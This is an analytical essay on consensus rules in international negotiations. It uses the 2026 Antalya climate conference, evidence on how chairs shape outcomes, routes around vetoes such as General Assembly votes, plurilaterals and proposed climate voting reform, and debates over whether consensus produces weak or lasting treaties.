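Øvrebø reports that the parties agreed, among other things, to set up an expert group on the indicators for measuring adaptation and to give the Adaptation Fund 5% of the proceeds from carbon credits under the Paris Agreement's new market. They also extended a work programme on the "just transition" for workers and communities by three years. But *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) reports that they put off the harder questions about a new just transition mechanism, including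 its funding, until the 2027 conference. Talks on cutting emissions and on the features of national climate plans ended without agreement. Carbon Brief calls the outcomes on just transition and on support after climate disasters fairly limited or procedural, which seems right.

Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, argues that the talks did not collapse and that the real mistake was to stake the conference on a cover decision. A presidency chooses whether to write such a text, which carries less political and legal weight than decisions on the formal agenda. This is a useful corrective to the headlines, but the parties were using the cover decision to try to settle the issues that mattered most to them, and the separate decisions did not settle those.

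### Who blocked it?

Chatterjee and Kung, writing for Third World Network, blame the EU. They say its threat to walk out over fossil fuels pushed developing countries beyond what they could accept, even though the draft already favoured the EU's priorities. Carbon Brief's summary spreads the blame more widely, citing "stark divisions" and the lack of clear references to fossil fuels or more climate finance.

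Chatterjee and Kung give the most detail on the private meetings, but they rely on unnamed sources and write for a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Their reporting also complicates the charge against the EU. Some of the countries that visited the Australians on Saturday said they could not join a consensus on a text that included voluntary initiatives such as the roadmap. Both sides were threatening a veto, and the EU was the one that had to carry out its threat because the presidency had written the text closer to the other side's position.

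Neither side's numbers are reliable evidence of who was isolated. Supporters of the fossil fuel wording cited a letter backed by about 130 countries. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support including the roadmap. The convention has fewer than 200 parties, so at least 30 would have to be in both groups. That is possible because the letter asked for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, and a country could want that without wanting Brazil's roadmap.

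The same distinction matters for judging the EU. O'Brien complained publicly that the pact did "not even mention fossil fuels". If the EU would have settled for the Dubai wording, the oil producers were refusing to repeat something they had accepted three years earlier. But if it insisted on the roadmap, as Chatterjee and Kung's sources say, it was demanding something that the parties had already declined to put in the Belém decision. Either way, the Dubai agreement would still stand if Antalya produced nothing, so the EU could reject the pact without losing the commitment it was trying to protect.

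## Evidence that chairing changes outcomes

To find out whether chairs matter, researchers look for pairs of negotiations that differed mainly in how the organisers ran them, since nobody can rerun the Antalya conference under a better chair to see whether the pact would have passed. Some researchers also measure whether agreements end up closer to what the chair's own government wanted.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

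Monheim's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The 'power of process'* (2013), compares three failed negotiations with three later ones that succeeded on the same subjects, under the same consensus rule and with most of the same states. Climate talks failed in Copenhagen in 2009 and succeeded in Cancún in 2010. Trade talks failed in Seattle in 1999 and succeeded in Doha in 2001. Talks on the Cartagena Protocol, the biosafety treaty, failed in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1999 and succeeded in Montreal in 2000.

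Monheim studied the Copenhagen and Cancún climate summits most closely. He held 55 confidential interviews, averaging about an hour, with senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, observers, and the Danish and Mexican organisers. He also observed climate and trade summits between 2010 and 2012, after Copenhagen.

In his thesis, Monheim argues that countries' interests hardly changed in the year between the Copenhagen and Cancún climate conferences, because the risks of climate change, the cost of dealing with it and the domestic politics of the main countries stayed much the same. Power did not shift either. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote the Copenhagen Accord, and every major country supported it, yet the conference only took note of it. A year later, the parties adopted the Cancún Agreements, which built on the same compromise. Monheim (2016)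 concludes that the way the host and the UN managed the talks explains much of the difference between the two outcomes.

He identifies four factors that organisers can influence: how open the process is, how capable the organisers are, how much authority the president has, and whether delegates explain their interests to each other or just defend their positions.

The Danes did badly on openness. As Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) recount in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, the Danish prime minister's office wrote a compromise text in private and called a secret meeting of 20 to 30 countries to discuss it a week before the conference. The United States, China and Russia asked for copies in advance, and the Danes sent them out even though Connie Hedegaard, the climate minister, feared a leak. On the second day of the conference, someone leaked a version to *The Guardian*.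 The leaked text favoured the United States, and most delegations had not known that the host was drafting anything.

The organisers were also in conflict with each other. Hedegaard's chief negotiator, Thomas Becker, resigned a few weeks before the conference after a struggle with the prime minister's office. When the heads of government arrived, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen replaced Hedegaard as conference president. On the last night he called for a vote, then told the delegates that he did not know "your rules".

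Mexico's president settled the rivalry between his ministries early and put the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, in charge. The Mexicans repeatedly said there would be "no Mexican text", and they let any party join the small meetings on the main disputes. All of Monheim's interviewees said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, while 76% said the Cancún process was transparent. Almost all of them (95%) supported Espinosa.

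On the last day in Cancún, Espinosa released a compromise text, and the delegates gave her a standing ovation. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge specialist in climate negotiations, writes in her *Global Policy* review of Monheim's book that the Danish and Mexican presidencies used many of the same techniques, but delegates forgave the Mexicans' mistakes and interpreted everything the Danes did negatively.

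The other two pairs fit the pattern, but less evidence supports them. The whole thesis draws on 62 interviews, which leaves few for trade and biosafety. In trade, Doha had more open meetings and a clearer draft than Seattle. In biosafety, Juan Mayr introduced the Vienna setting between the Cartagena and Montreal conferences. But he had also presided over the end of the failed Cartagena talks, so a change of chair cannot explain the success in Montreal.

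### Trust in the chair

When the same technique succeeds under one chair and fails under another, the reason may be what delegates think of the chair. Walker and Biedenkopf test this by comparing Copenhagen with the 2015 Paris conference. They define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the other person to behave well. A chair can hold closed meetings or write the text only if the parties let her, and doing so makes them vulnerable because they give up some control over the result.

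In their account, delegates judge a chair on ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means knowing the subject and the rules, and integrity means being impartial and running an open process. Benevolence means that delegates believe the chair cares about them, a belief that usually takes months of personal contact to build. Their evidence comes from 31 interviews, mostly with negotiators, and from memoirs, conference records and earlier research, including Monheim's.

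Denmark lost other countries' trust in its integrity before the conference began. It had obtained the presidency when it was Latin America's turn, partly by promising Brazil and other developing countries a legally binding agreement. Rasmussen then announced that he would aim for a political agreement first and turn it into a legal one later. Brazil, South Africa, India and China responded by insisting on strict adherence to the rules.

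France put a lot of effort into personal contact. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister and conference president, made about one round-the-world trip a month in the year before Paris. The French also gave jobs to people with a reputation for being difficult. Venezuela's Claudia Salerno, for example, ran the talks on the treaty's preamble. In Copenhagen, she had banged her nameplate on the desk until her hand bled because Rasmussen would not let her speak.

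The most useful part of the study compares how the parties responded when the two presidencies tried the same thing. The parties refused when the Danes asked to form a small group of friends of the chair, but in Paris they accepted Fabius's decision to move all the talks behind closed doors for the last two days. When the Danes said they would present a compromise text, delegates rejected the idea before seeing the text, though one experienced negotiator thought the text was well balanced. The French let the parties choose between a compilation of everyone's proposals and a shorter text with compromise wording, and they chose the shorter one.

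The Danes lost a full day in the second week to arguments about procedure. The closing plenary slipped from Friday to Saturday, by which time most of the leaders who might have defended the accord had gone home. The French gained a day by persuading delegates to set up their working groups on the Sunday evening before the official opening. These events are better evidence than people's later opinions of Rasmussen and Fabius, because they were on record before anyone knew how the conferences would end.

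The interviews are harder to interpret. Most interviewees called the Paris process transparent, even though the French kept the main breakthroughs secret until the end. Their answers may reflect how much they liked the French, or the result, more than how much information they received.

### How France shaped the Paris text

According to Walker and Biedenkopf, the French chose the more ambitious of two options whenever they could. One interviewee said the French had a choice between "a high equilibrium and a low equilibrium". In the five-state example, this is like a chair proposing 4 when 2 would also have passed. If this account is right, the French presidency affected what the Paris Agreement contained as well as whether it passed. But the account relies on a handful of interviews, and France has an interest in people believing it.

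*How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026) gives a different account of the drafting, in which the French built the text from what delegations told them in constant short meetings and circulated new drafts each morning. Delegates felt they recognised their own wording in the final agreement. Both accounts can be true, since a presidency can collect wording from everyone and still decide what to keep. A delegate who recognises a favourite phrase may not notice which other phrases the presidency dropped.

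Walker and Biedenkopf conclude that a chair who needs the consent of 195 parties should be impartial, and contrast this with Kydd's argument for biased mediators. But France was already subject to strict EU climate rules and wanted other countries to accept more obligations too, so it was not neutral about the outcome. Delegates seem to have tolerated this because France treated the different groups fairly and wanted a stronger agreement rather than a benefit for France alone.

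### Do chairs favour their own country?

The clearest evidence on national advantage comes from the Council of the European Union, where governments take turns holding the presidency for six months each. Tallberg (2006), in *Comparative perspectives*, reports that EU governments used the presidency both to make negotiations more efficient and to influence who gained from them. He found signs of the same thing in talks on security, trade and the environment, including UN conferences, but for those he relied mainly on other people's accounts.

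It can be hard to tell from a single case whether the chair changed the outcome. In December 2000, EU leaders met in Nice to decide how many votes each country would have in the Council. France, which held the presidency, kept the same number of votes as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. France may have used the presidency to secure this, but it would have fought for parity whoever presided, and it could have vetoed the treaty.

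Statistical studies try to separate the two by comparing many decisions. Several use a data set of 66 proposals for EU laws pending between 1999 and 2001. For each disputed issue, it records on a scale from 0 to 100 what every government, the European Commission and the European Parliament wanted, and what they agreed.

Thomson, in *The council presidency in the European Union* (2008), found that outcomes were closer to the position of the country that held the presidency when the law was adopted, after accounting for how extreme each country's position was, its voting power and the decision rule. Warntjen, in *The Council Presidency* (2008), notes that this result met a significance threshold of 10%, which is looser than the usual 5%. A separate analysis of the same data by Schalk and colleagues also found a benefit only at the adoption stage.

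The scale makes it hard to say how large the advantage is. If one dispute is about a transition period of 1 to 11 years and another is about a budget of €100 million to €1.1 billion, ten points would mean one year in the first and €100 million in the second. An average gain in points across many issues therefore has no clear meaning, and Warntjen warns that comparing distances this way can mislead.

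Warntjen instead compares the result on each issue with a prediction of the result without special influence from the presidency. If governments compromise, the result should be near the weighted average of their positions, but if they bargain hard, it should be the ideal of the least eager state whose consent is needed. For the five states under consensus, with equal weights, the first method predicts 5.8 and the second predicts 2. If they agree on 4 while E is in the chair, E appears to have lost influence by one method and gained it by the other. Warntjen uses both methods, accounts for support from the Commission and the Parliament, and still finds that a country benefits from holding the presidency in the final stages.

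One explanation is that chairs control the final text. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of the research, says that chairs bias the outcome by drafting the text and deciding when to call a vote or declare consensus, with little or no benefit to the other members. But a presidency could also produce this pattern without changing any text, by hurrying through the laws that already suited it and leaving the rest to the next presidency.

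These findings may not carry over to UN conferences. The EU had only 15 members at the time, they had worked together for years, and in many areas the presidency could threaten to call a vote. A chair has less room to favour her own country when any of 190 states can block agreement by objecting.

### Four cases from the UN

Spyros Blavoukos and Dimitris Bourantonis, in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations*, ask when chairs at the UN can pursue their own aims. In their account, a chair has more scope if her mandate is broad or vague, and if she has private information and "political capital" (legitimacy and the support of other states). Consensus rules and close supervision reduce her scope. They then examine four chairs who each tried to push through a plan.

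| Chair | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Security Council, January 1992 | Give Russia the Soviet Union's permanent seat without a debate on reforming the Council | Succeeded |
| Razali Ismail of Malaysia, working group on Security Council reform, 1997 | Add five permanent members in stages | Failed |
| Paul Engo of Cameroon, Law of the Sea seabed committee, 1977 | Move the text on mining towards the developing countries' position | Failed |
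| United States and Soviet Union, disarmament committee, 1962–68 | Focus on arms control and finish the NPT | Succeeded |

Britain called the Security Council's first summit of heads of state and government. Leaders at that level don't have to submit credentials, so nobody had an occasion to challenge Russia's. The British chair then used the welcome address to accept Russia as the Soviet successor. Some countries that wanted permanent seats were unhappy, but none blocked Russia's succession.

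The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament committee and could put draft treaties before it. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted to hold their own conference in 1968 to agree on a common position on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). To finish the treaty before that conference, the co-chairs sent the UN General Assembly an overly optimistic report and sponsored a resolution that set a deadline of 15 March 1968. Shortly before the deadline, they presented a draft with a few concessions, so that the other members would have taken the blame if the negotiations had failed.

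Razali had consulted 165 of the UN's 185 members. The Security Council's five permanent members backed his plan, as did Germany, Japan, Brazil and India, which hoped for seats. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, opposed it because choosing a few of its members for permanent seats would have divided the rest. The plan failed because the working group needed consensus. Engo's text on seabed mining also failed for lack of support.

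Blavoukos and Bourantonis conclude that political support matters most and can make up for a narrow mandate or a strict decision rule. This is plausible, but their two successes are weak evidence that chairing changed the outcome. The other permanent members supported Britain, and the disarmament chairs were the two superpowers, which might have got their way without the chair. Razali's failure is more informative because it shows that great-power support was not enough on its own. Blavoukos and Bourantonis also found little documentary evidence about private information, which Tallberg considers one of a chair's main advantages.

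### Other explanations

In each of Monheim's pairs, the successful negotiation came after the failed one. Negotiators in Cancún had the Copenhagen Accord to work from and feared that another failure would end the UN climate process. Monheim accepts that this helped. Depledge thinks it mattered much more than he does, and says Cancún's main achievement was to ratify what Copenhagen had produced. She adds that Cancún had fewer delegates, fewer heads of government and much lower expectations.

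The climate talks of 2000 and 2001 support her argument. They failed in The Hague and succeeded in Bonn eight months later under the same president, Jan Pronk of the Netherlands. Even this comparison is not a clean test, because the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol between the two meetings.

Still, talks that fail once can fail again. The plastics talks failed in Busan and then in Geneva, and the NPT review conferences have failed three times in a row. Monheim's design excludes such cases because he chose pairs in which the second attempt succeeded. Measuring how much good management adds would also require looking at second attempts that failed, some of which probably had good chairs.

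Countries' interests also changed. In July 2010, between Copenhagen and Cancún, the US Senate gave up on passing a climate bill. The changes before Paris were larger. The United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in November 2014, the price of renewable energy fell sharply, and countries moved to a system in which each set its own emission target. Walker and Biedenkopf list these changes and claim only that a trusted chair was one of several necessary factors. Even that is hard to prove by comparing two conferences that differed in so many ways.

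Tørstad calls Copenhagen's failure procedural rather than substantive, citing an analysis of government statements in which criticism of the procedure outnumbered praise by almost four to one. Those complaints may have been sincere, but a state that dislikes a deal may also find it convenient to criticise the procedure. Tørstad also advises future presidencies to get the major powers to agree before the conference, which suggests that substance matters a good deal.

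The comparison between Copenhagen and Cancún also depends on what counts as success. The Copenhagen Accord failed after five countries opposed it in the closing plenary, while Espinosa adopted the Cancún Agreements over Bolivia's objection. If she had treated that objection as a veto, Cancún would count as a failure too, despite the same preparations. The president's authority clearly mattered in that ruling, but the two conferences differed less than the words "failure" and "success" suggest.

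The best-supported conclusion is that poor chairing can prevent a deal that the major powers already support. There is much less evidence that good chairing can produce an agreement when no terms fall within every state's real limits, and Monheim says that even a perfect process can't persuade countries to act against their interests. The EU studies find that chairs' own countries gain a real advantage at the final stage, but nobody has shown how large it would be at a global conference.

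A chair's nationality may affect how easily she earns trust. Depledge noticed that the chairs of the successful conferences in Monheim's book came from developing countries, while the chairs of the failed conferences came from developed countries. She suggests that developing countries more readily accept the authority of a chair from another developing country. France's success in Paris, a few months after her review, did not fit this pattern. In IÉSEG's *Petro-states and climate negotiations*, Walker says that some countries may have to work harder to gain trust, but that a chair's performance matters more than nationality.

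The split presidency in Antalya was not a clean test of what happens when the chair does not share the host's interests. Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026) pointed out in March that one country usually both hosts and chairs. An Australian broker would have had less need of a success at home, but Kurum kept the conference presidency and presented the final text.

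## Voting, smaller groups and other ways around a veto

A state can veto a text only in a body whose rules allow it. The other states can take the text to a body that votes, negotiate a treaty elsewhere, agree among themselves, or leave and found a new organisation. They can also try to change the rules. None of these routes makes the objector accept the result, so they work best when the agreement can succeed without that state.

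### Taking the text to the General Assembly

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1994. By the summer of 1996 Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the talks, had replaced a heavily bracketed draft with a chair's text. India rejected this text because it did not commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for disarmament. India also objected to the clause on entry into force, which required 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify the treaty. In August India blocked the Conference from adopting the treaty or sending it to the UN General Assembly in New York.

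Australia then put the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

India had lost its veto over the text, but the 44-state clause gave it another over the treaty's entry into force. Britain, China and Russia had wanted the clause so that the treaty would also bind India, Pakistan and Israel, and dropping the clause would have put their support at risk. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

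The treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring stations are running, and from mid-1998 to the end of 2025 only North Korea announced a nuclear test. However, several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996, so the treaty cannot be the only reason for the decline in testing.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exporting conventional weapons, needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. The United States had agreed in 2009 to take part on condition that the talks worked by consensus. A first conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time. At the second, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text proposed by the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN has no fixed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and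 Woolcott accepted that the three objections had blocked the text.

Five days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Woolcott's decision to respect the veto had caused only a short delay, and the outvoted states could not say that he had cheated them. Patricia Espinosa could not turn to a higher body when Bolivia objected in Cancún, because none can vote on decisions under the climate convention.

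The consensus rule still affected the treaty's content. The treaty's controls on ammunition are weaker than those on weapons, largely because of American objections, and the Assembly voted on the text unchanged. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify, so the treaty still contains a concession to a country that never joined. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020.

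In both cases the chair had produced a complete text without brackets before the talks failed. The General Assembly can adopt a finished treaty in an afternoon but would struggle to negotiate one, so a chair who expects a veto still has good reason to finish the draft.

### Starting outside

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left the consensus talks before they had a draft treaty to take elsewhere. In May 1996 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed only to restrict the mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

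States negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula and a long transition period. Under consensus it could have held out for both, but it did not have the votes, so it withdrew its proposals. The conference then adopted the treaty without voting.

In 2016 the General Assembly called a conference to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, also under rules that allowed voting. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the treaty.

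| Treaty | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | States that have joined | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 158–3–5 | About 178, but not in force | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | No vote | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 154–3–23 | About 116 | United States, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 122–1–1 | About 74 | All nuclear-armed states |

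The landmine ban has achieved much more than the nuclear ban because many of its members had mines to give up and have destroyed tens of millions of them. No member of the nuclear ban has nuclear weapons, so the treaty depends on making those weapons less acceptable to states that reject it. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

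Campaigners hope to use one of these routes for autonomous weapons, where talks also run by consensus.

### Agreements among some WTO members

WTO members who want to move ahead without the rest can write a plurilateral agreement, but they need everyone's consent to add it to Annex 4, the part of the WTO's founding treaty that lists such agreements.

The largest of these agreements, on investment facilitation, would make rules and approval procedures for foreign investors simpler and more transparent. It has 131 participants, 79% of WTO members, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026), by the former WTO official Peter Ungphakorn. The participants have proposed adding it to Annex 4 twelve times, starting at the Abu Dhabi ministerial conference in 2024, and failed every time. At least once, India was the only member to object.

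India argues that agreements among some members undermine a system meant for all of them, and that investment is outside the WTO's mandate. The second argument goes back to Cancún, where investment was one of the four Singapore issues, and to 2004, when members dropped it from the Doha Round. Supporters reply that India would have no new obligations if it stayed out. But if Annex 4 becomes easy to use, the larger economies could write rules on other subjects without India and later press it to sign.

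The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026 did not break the deadlock. It ended late, without even a deal to extend the members' long-standing ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The extension was almost the only substantive decision put to ministers, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The chair, Cameroon's trade minister Luc Magloire Mbarga Atangana, said "we ran out of time".

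In a fuller explanation to members in September, Cameroon wrote that most ministers had left the last four ministerial conferences after about two days, before the decision-making phase began. This makes a chair's job much harder, because the people who stay to the end often lack the authority to trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Cameroon suggested changing the order of work so that ministers are present for the decisions, but it did not question consensus itself.

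Reform talks since then have made little progress. On 1 October, Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, told the committee that oversees the negotiations, "Are we stuck? Yes," as quoted in Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). Two weeks later the African, Caribbean and Pacific group circulated a paper in which it insisted that plurilateral agreements must concern issues within the WTO's mandate and are not a fallback for when consensus fails. Forty of the group's 64 members participate in the investment agreement. Trade β Blog finds the group's position inconsistent with that and says India could have written much of the paper. Another possible explanation is that these countries like this agreement but, as small economies, want to keep a veto over later ones.

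The participants could apply the agreement as a separate treaty. They would have an agreement in force, but would have to do without the WTO's committees, staff and dispute procedures.

### Leaving and founding anew

The United States and the European Community faced a similar problem in the Uruguay Round but had far more leverage. They wanted every country to accept new rules on services and intellectual property along with the old ones on goods. After the previous round ended in 1979, most developing countries had declined to sign the new side agreements on subjects such as subsidies, and they kept their existing rights under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Those countries could have done the same in the Uruguay Round.

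The two powers therefore used a new treaty instead of amending GATT. The treaty set up the World Trade Organization and contained a new legal version of GATT along with all the new agreements, and a country had to accept the whole package to join. The United States and the Community then withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations to any country that remained only in the old GATT. A developing country could still refuse the new rules on patents, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

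Richard Steinberg, an American law professor and political scientist, argues in a 2002 article, *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, that trade rounds usually begin with bargaining by the rules, in which every member has a say, and end with bargaining by power, in which the members with the largest markets determine the package. Nobody formally breaks the consensus rule, because weaker countries consent in the end. Steinberg borrows the term "organized hypocrisy" for this gap between formal equality and actual influence.

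His argument also explains why powerful states keep the consensus rule. They could not get weighted voting past the other members, and under one vote per country, developing countries would outnumber them. Consensus lets them block what they dislike. It also shows them what weaker countries want, which helps them design a package those countries will accept, and it makes the result look legitimate.

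The close of the Uruguay Round supports Steinberg's account well, though weaker countries did win some concessions, such as an end to the quotas that rich countries had imposed on their textiles. The Doha Round fits his account less well. A year after his article appeared, the United States and the EU failed to push a deal through in Cancún, and they have not re-founded the trading system since.

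### How a threat to leave changes what a holdout accepts

In the five-state pollution talks, state A refuses any limit above 4 because it prefers the status quo. Suppose C, D and E can form their own agreement with a limit of 6 and shut outsiders out of their markets. Exclusion would leave A 3 units worse off, while joining would leave it only 2 units worse off. A therefore joins, although it dislikes a limit of 6 as much as before. The highest limit it will accept has risen from 4 to 7.

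A also has to believe that the others would really leave. C, D and E each gain 4 units from a limit of 4 and 6 units from a limit of 6, so leaving benefits them only if each loses less than 2 units by doing without A and B. If the pollution comes mostly from A, they will lose more than that, and A can ignore the threat.

Going ahead without A can even make A harder to satisfy. If the others cut pollution and do not punish outsiders, A gets some cleaner air without making cuts itself. If that air is worth 1 unit to A, it will now refuse any limit above 3, because a limit of 4 leaves it with no gain.

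This is why re-founding worked in trade and would be much harder in climate or arms control. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty even though they could expect the General Assembly to then vote on it, because being outvoted did them very little harm. India likewise loses little by staying out of an agreement on investment procedures. The EU threatened to walk out in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung, but it had no rival agreement to join. It could deprive the oil producers of the pact, but they could manage without one.

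Some states can penalize countries that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries with strong climate policies form a "climate club" and put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. The EU's carbon border charge on certain imports is a limited step in that direction, and many developing countries complained about it in the closing plenary. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) reports that the first Antalya draft called on developed countries to phase out trade measures with harmful side effects by the end of 2027. By agreeing to that, the EU would have given up some of its leverage over holdouts.

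A chair cannot easily make such a threat herself, since the holdout would stop treating her as a broker. But she can tell A privately that the others are preparing to leave. By Kydd's logic, A is more likely to believe this from a chair who clearly wants A to stay. She can also time her final text so that A has to decide soon after hearing this, and add a small concession that A's minister can show at home. In the example, she could offer A a limit of 5 instead of 6, which C, D and E might accept to avoid the trouble of leaving. If she exaggerates their readiness to leave and A finds out, A will discount her next warning.

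### A fallback vote in the climate talks

In May 2011, five months after Espinosa overruled Bolivia, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the climate convention. UNFCCC's *Revised proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico* (2011) sets out the version they submitted that December. Parties would first make every effort to reach consensus. If that failed, three quarters of the parties present and voting could adopt a decision. The financial rules and certain decisions on funding would still need consensus. Supporters included Chile, Colombia, Panama and Indonesia.

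The exception for money existed because donor countries had insisted on consensus for finance since before COP1. More than 150 of the convention's 198 parties are developing countries, so by voting together they could reach three quarters without any donor's vote.

Associated Press (2011) reported that many delegates gave the proposal little chance from the start because countries large and small guard their power to block decisions. According to Third World Network, Australia objected in Lima in 2014 that having different rules for different parties might not help to implement the convention, and the parties deferred the item to Paris. At the opening of the Antalya conference in 2026, they again agreed not to discuss it.

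Parties can amend the convention itself by a three-quarters vote, but they need consensus to change the rules of procedure. Chris Bowen's remark after the conference that "you also need consensus to change consensus", quoted in Al-Monitor's *Bad COP, worse COP* (2026), is therefore true only of the rules. *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's blog post, describes the amendment route, drawing on a briefing by the Center for International Environmental Law. An amendment takes effect once three quarters of all parties, or 149 countries, have ratified it, and it applies only to countries that have done so.

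That last condition makes the route much less useful. Saudi Arabia could decline to ratify and insist that the old rule still applied to it. The chair would then have to manage two groups of states under different decision rules, which may be what Australia had in mind in Lima. The states that lost the vote could also retaliate by refusing to approve agendas, as Russia did in 2013.

Tuvalu tried a smaller step at a consultation in Antalya on 12 November 2026, when it asked for a working group to study the voting options, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin report quoted in *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). Monaco supported the idea. The Arab Group opposed it and said consensus was the only way forward. Another group, which includes Mexico, proposed adopting the draft rules of procedure, including the voting rule.

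The first draft of the cover decision, four days later, addressed the subject in three paragraphs, which Goodfellow quotes. Paragraph 136 recognised the need for a "consensus based" process. Paragraph 137 would have launched high-level consultations on the process and its decision-making, led by the presidencies of COP31, COP32 and COP33. Paragraph 138 invited written views and planned a dialogue in June 2027. The draft included neither a vote nor Tuvalu's working group. By describing the process as consensus-based, it also partly settled the question the consultations were supposed to examine. The parties never adopted the cover decision, so it gave the consultations no mandate.

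Panama went furthest, demanding before the closing plenary a way to adopt decisions by simple majority when consensus fails. It also wrote that it would object to any decision that did not reform the rules, which amounted to threatening a veto (Goodfellow, 2026, *The COP We Need #6*).

The best argument for a fallback vote is that it might rarely be needed, because a state that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise while the others still want its consent. Kemp, in *Framework for the future*, adds that voting would be quicker and would allow agreements that cover most of the world without waiting for the rest. Joanna Depledge, in *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* (Climate Home News), suggests requiring either seven eighths of the parties or separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Clear voting rules would also make the conference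 less dependent on the president's judgement of whether consensus exists.

Majority voting faces political obstacles. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, consider a move to it highly unlikely. Vihma, in *Climate of Consensus*, agrees that it is not viable in general, though voting on a limited set of issues could help. A vote might also achieve little, because most conference decisions do not bind states in the way a treaty does. An outvoted oil producer could ignore a call to move away from fossil fuels.

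The supporters of voting would not always win either. *Climate Negotiations Need a Floor for Progress* (Librizzi and Pulgar-Vidal, 2026) reports that 126 parties backed wording on fossil fuels in Antalya. That is 64% of the 198 parties, enough for the simple majority that Panama wanted. Under the rule proposed by Papua New Guinea and Mexico, 43 votes against would have defeated the wording, and the Arab Group alone has 22 members.

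Under the same rule, the conference might instead have adopted the pact that failed. If the 32 countries on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's list of objectors had been the only ones to vote no, 96 votes in favour would have been enough. That text did not mention fossil fuels, and adopting it would have overridden the objections of Panama, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands.

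## Weak agreements or lasting ones: what consensus produces

Critics say consensus produces weak agreements because the least willing state has to accept them, as Underdal's law predicts. Defenders say it produces lasting ones because states stick to what they have accepted. Both can be right about the same agreement, since states have little reason to leave one that requires little of them.

Testing the claim that consensus produces weak agreements mainly means asking how much the text requires states to change when they adopt it. For the claim that consensus builds buy-in, the main questions are how many states join and whether they comply. Whether states tighten the agreement later matters to both claims, because a weak start does less harm if they soon improve on it.

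### Agreements that are easy to obey

In the early 1990s, several scholars of law and politics pointed out that states comply with most treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that this record is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seems, because states choose which treaties to make and may choose ones that require little of them. They compare states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, perhaps because it has switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

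They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so researchers have to estimate it from the status quo at signing or from the trend before signing.

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating, each country must threaten to suspend the treaty long enough to cancel the other's gain from cheating. In their numerical example, a 5% cut requires a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods. Even a threat to end the treaty permanently cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. States that are unwilling to punish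 each other can therefore make only shallow treaties, and will mostly comply with them.

Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, a regional effort against marine pollution, by dropping any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and pollution then increased. Rules on oil tankers, by contrast, became more effective. Until 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention required them to install separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive.

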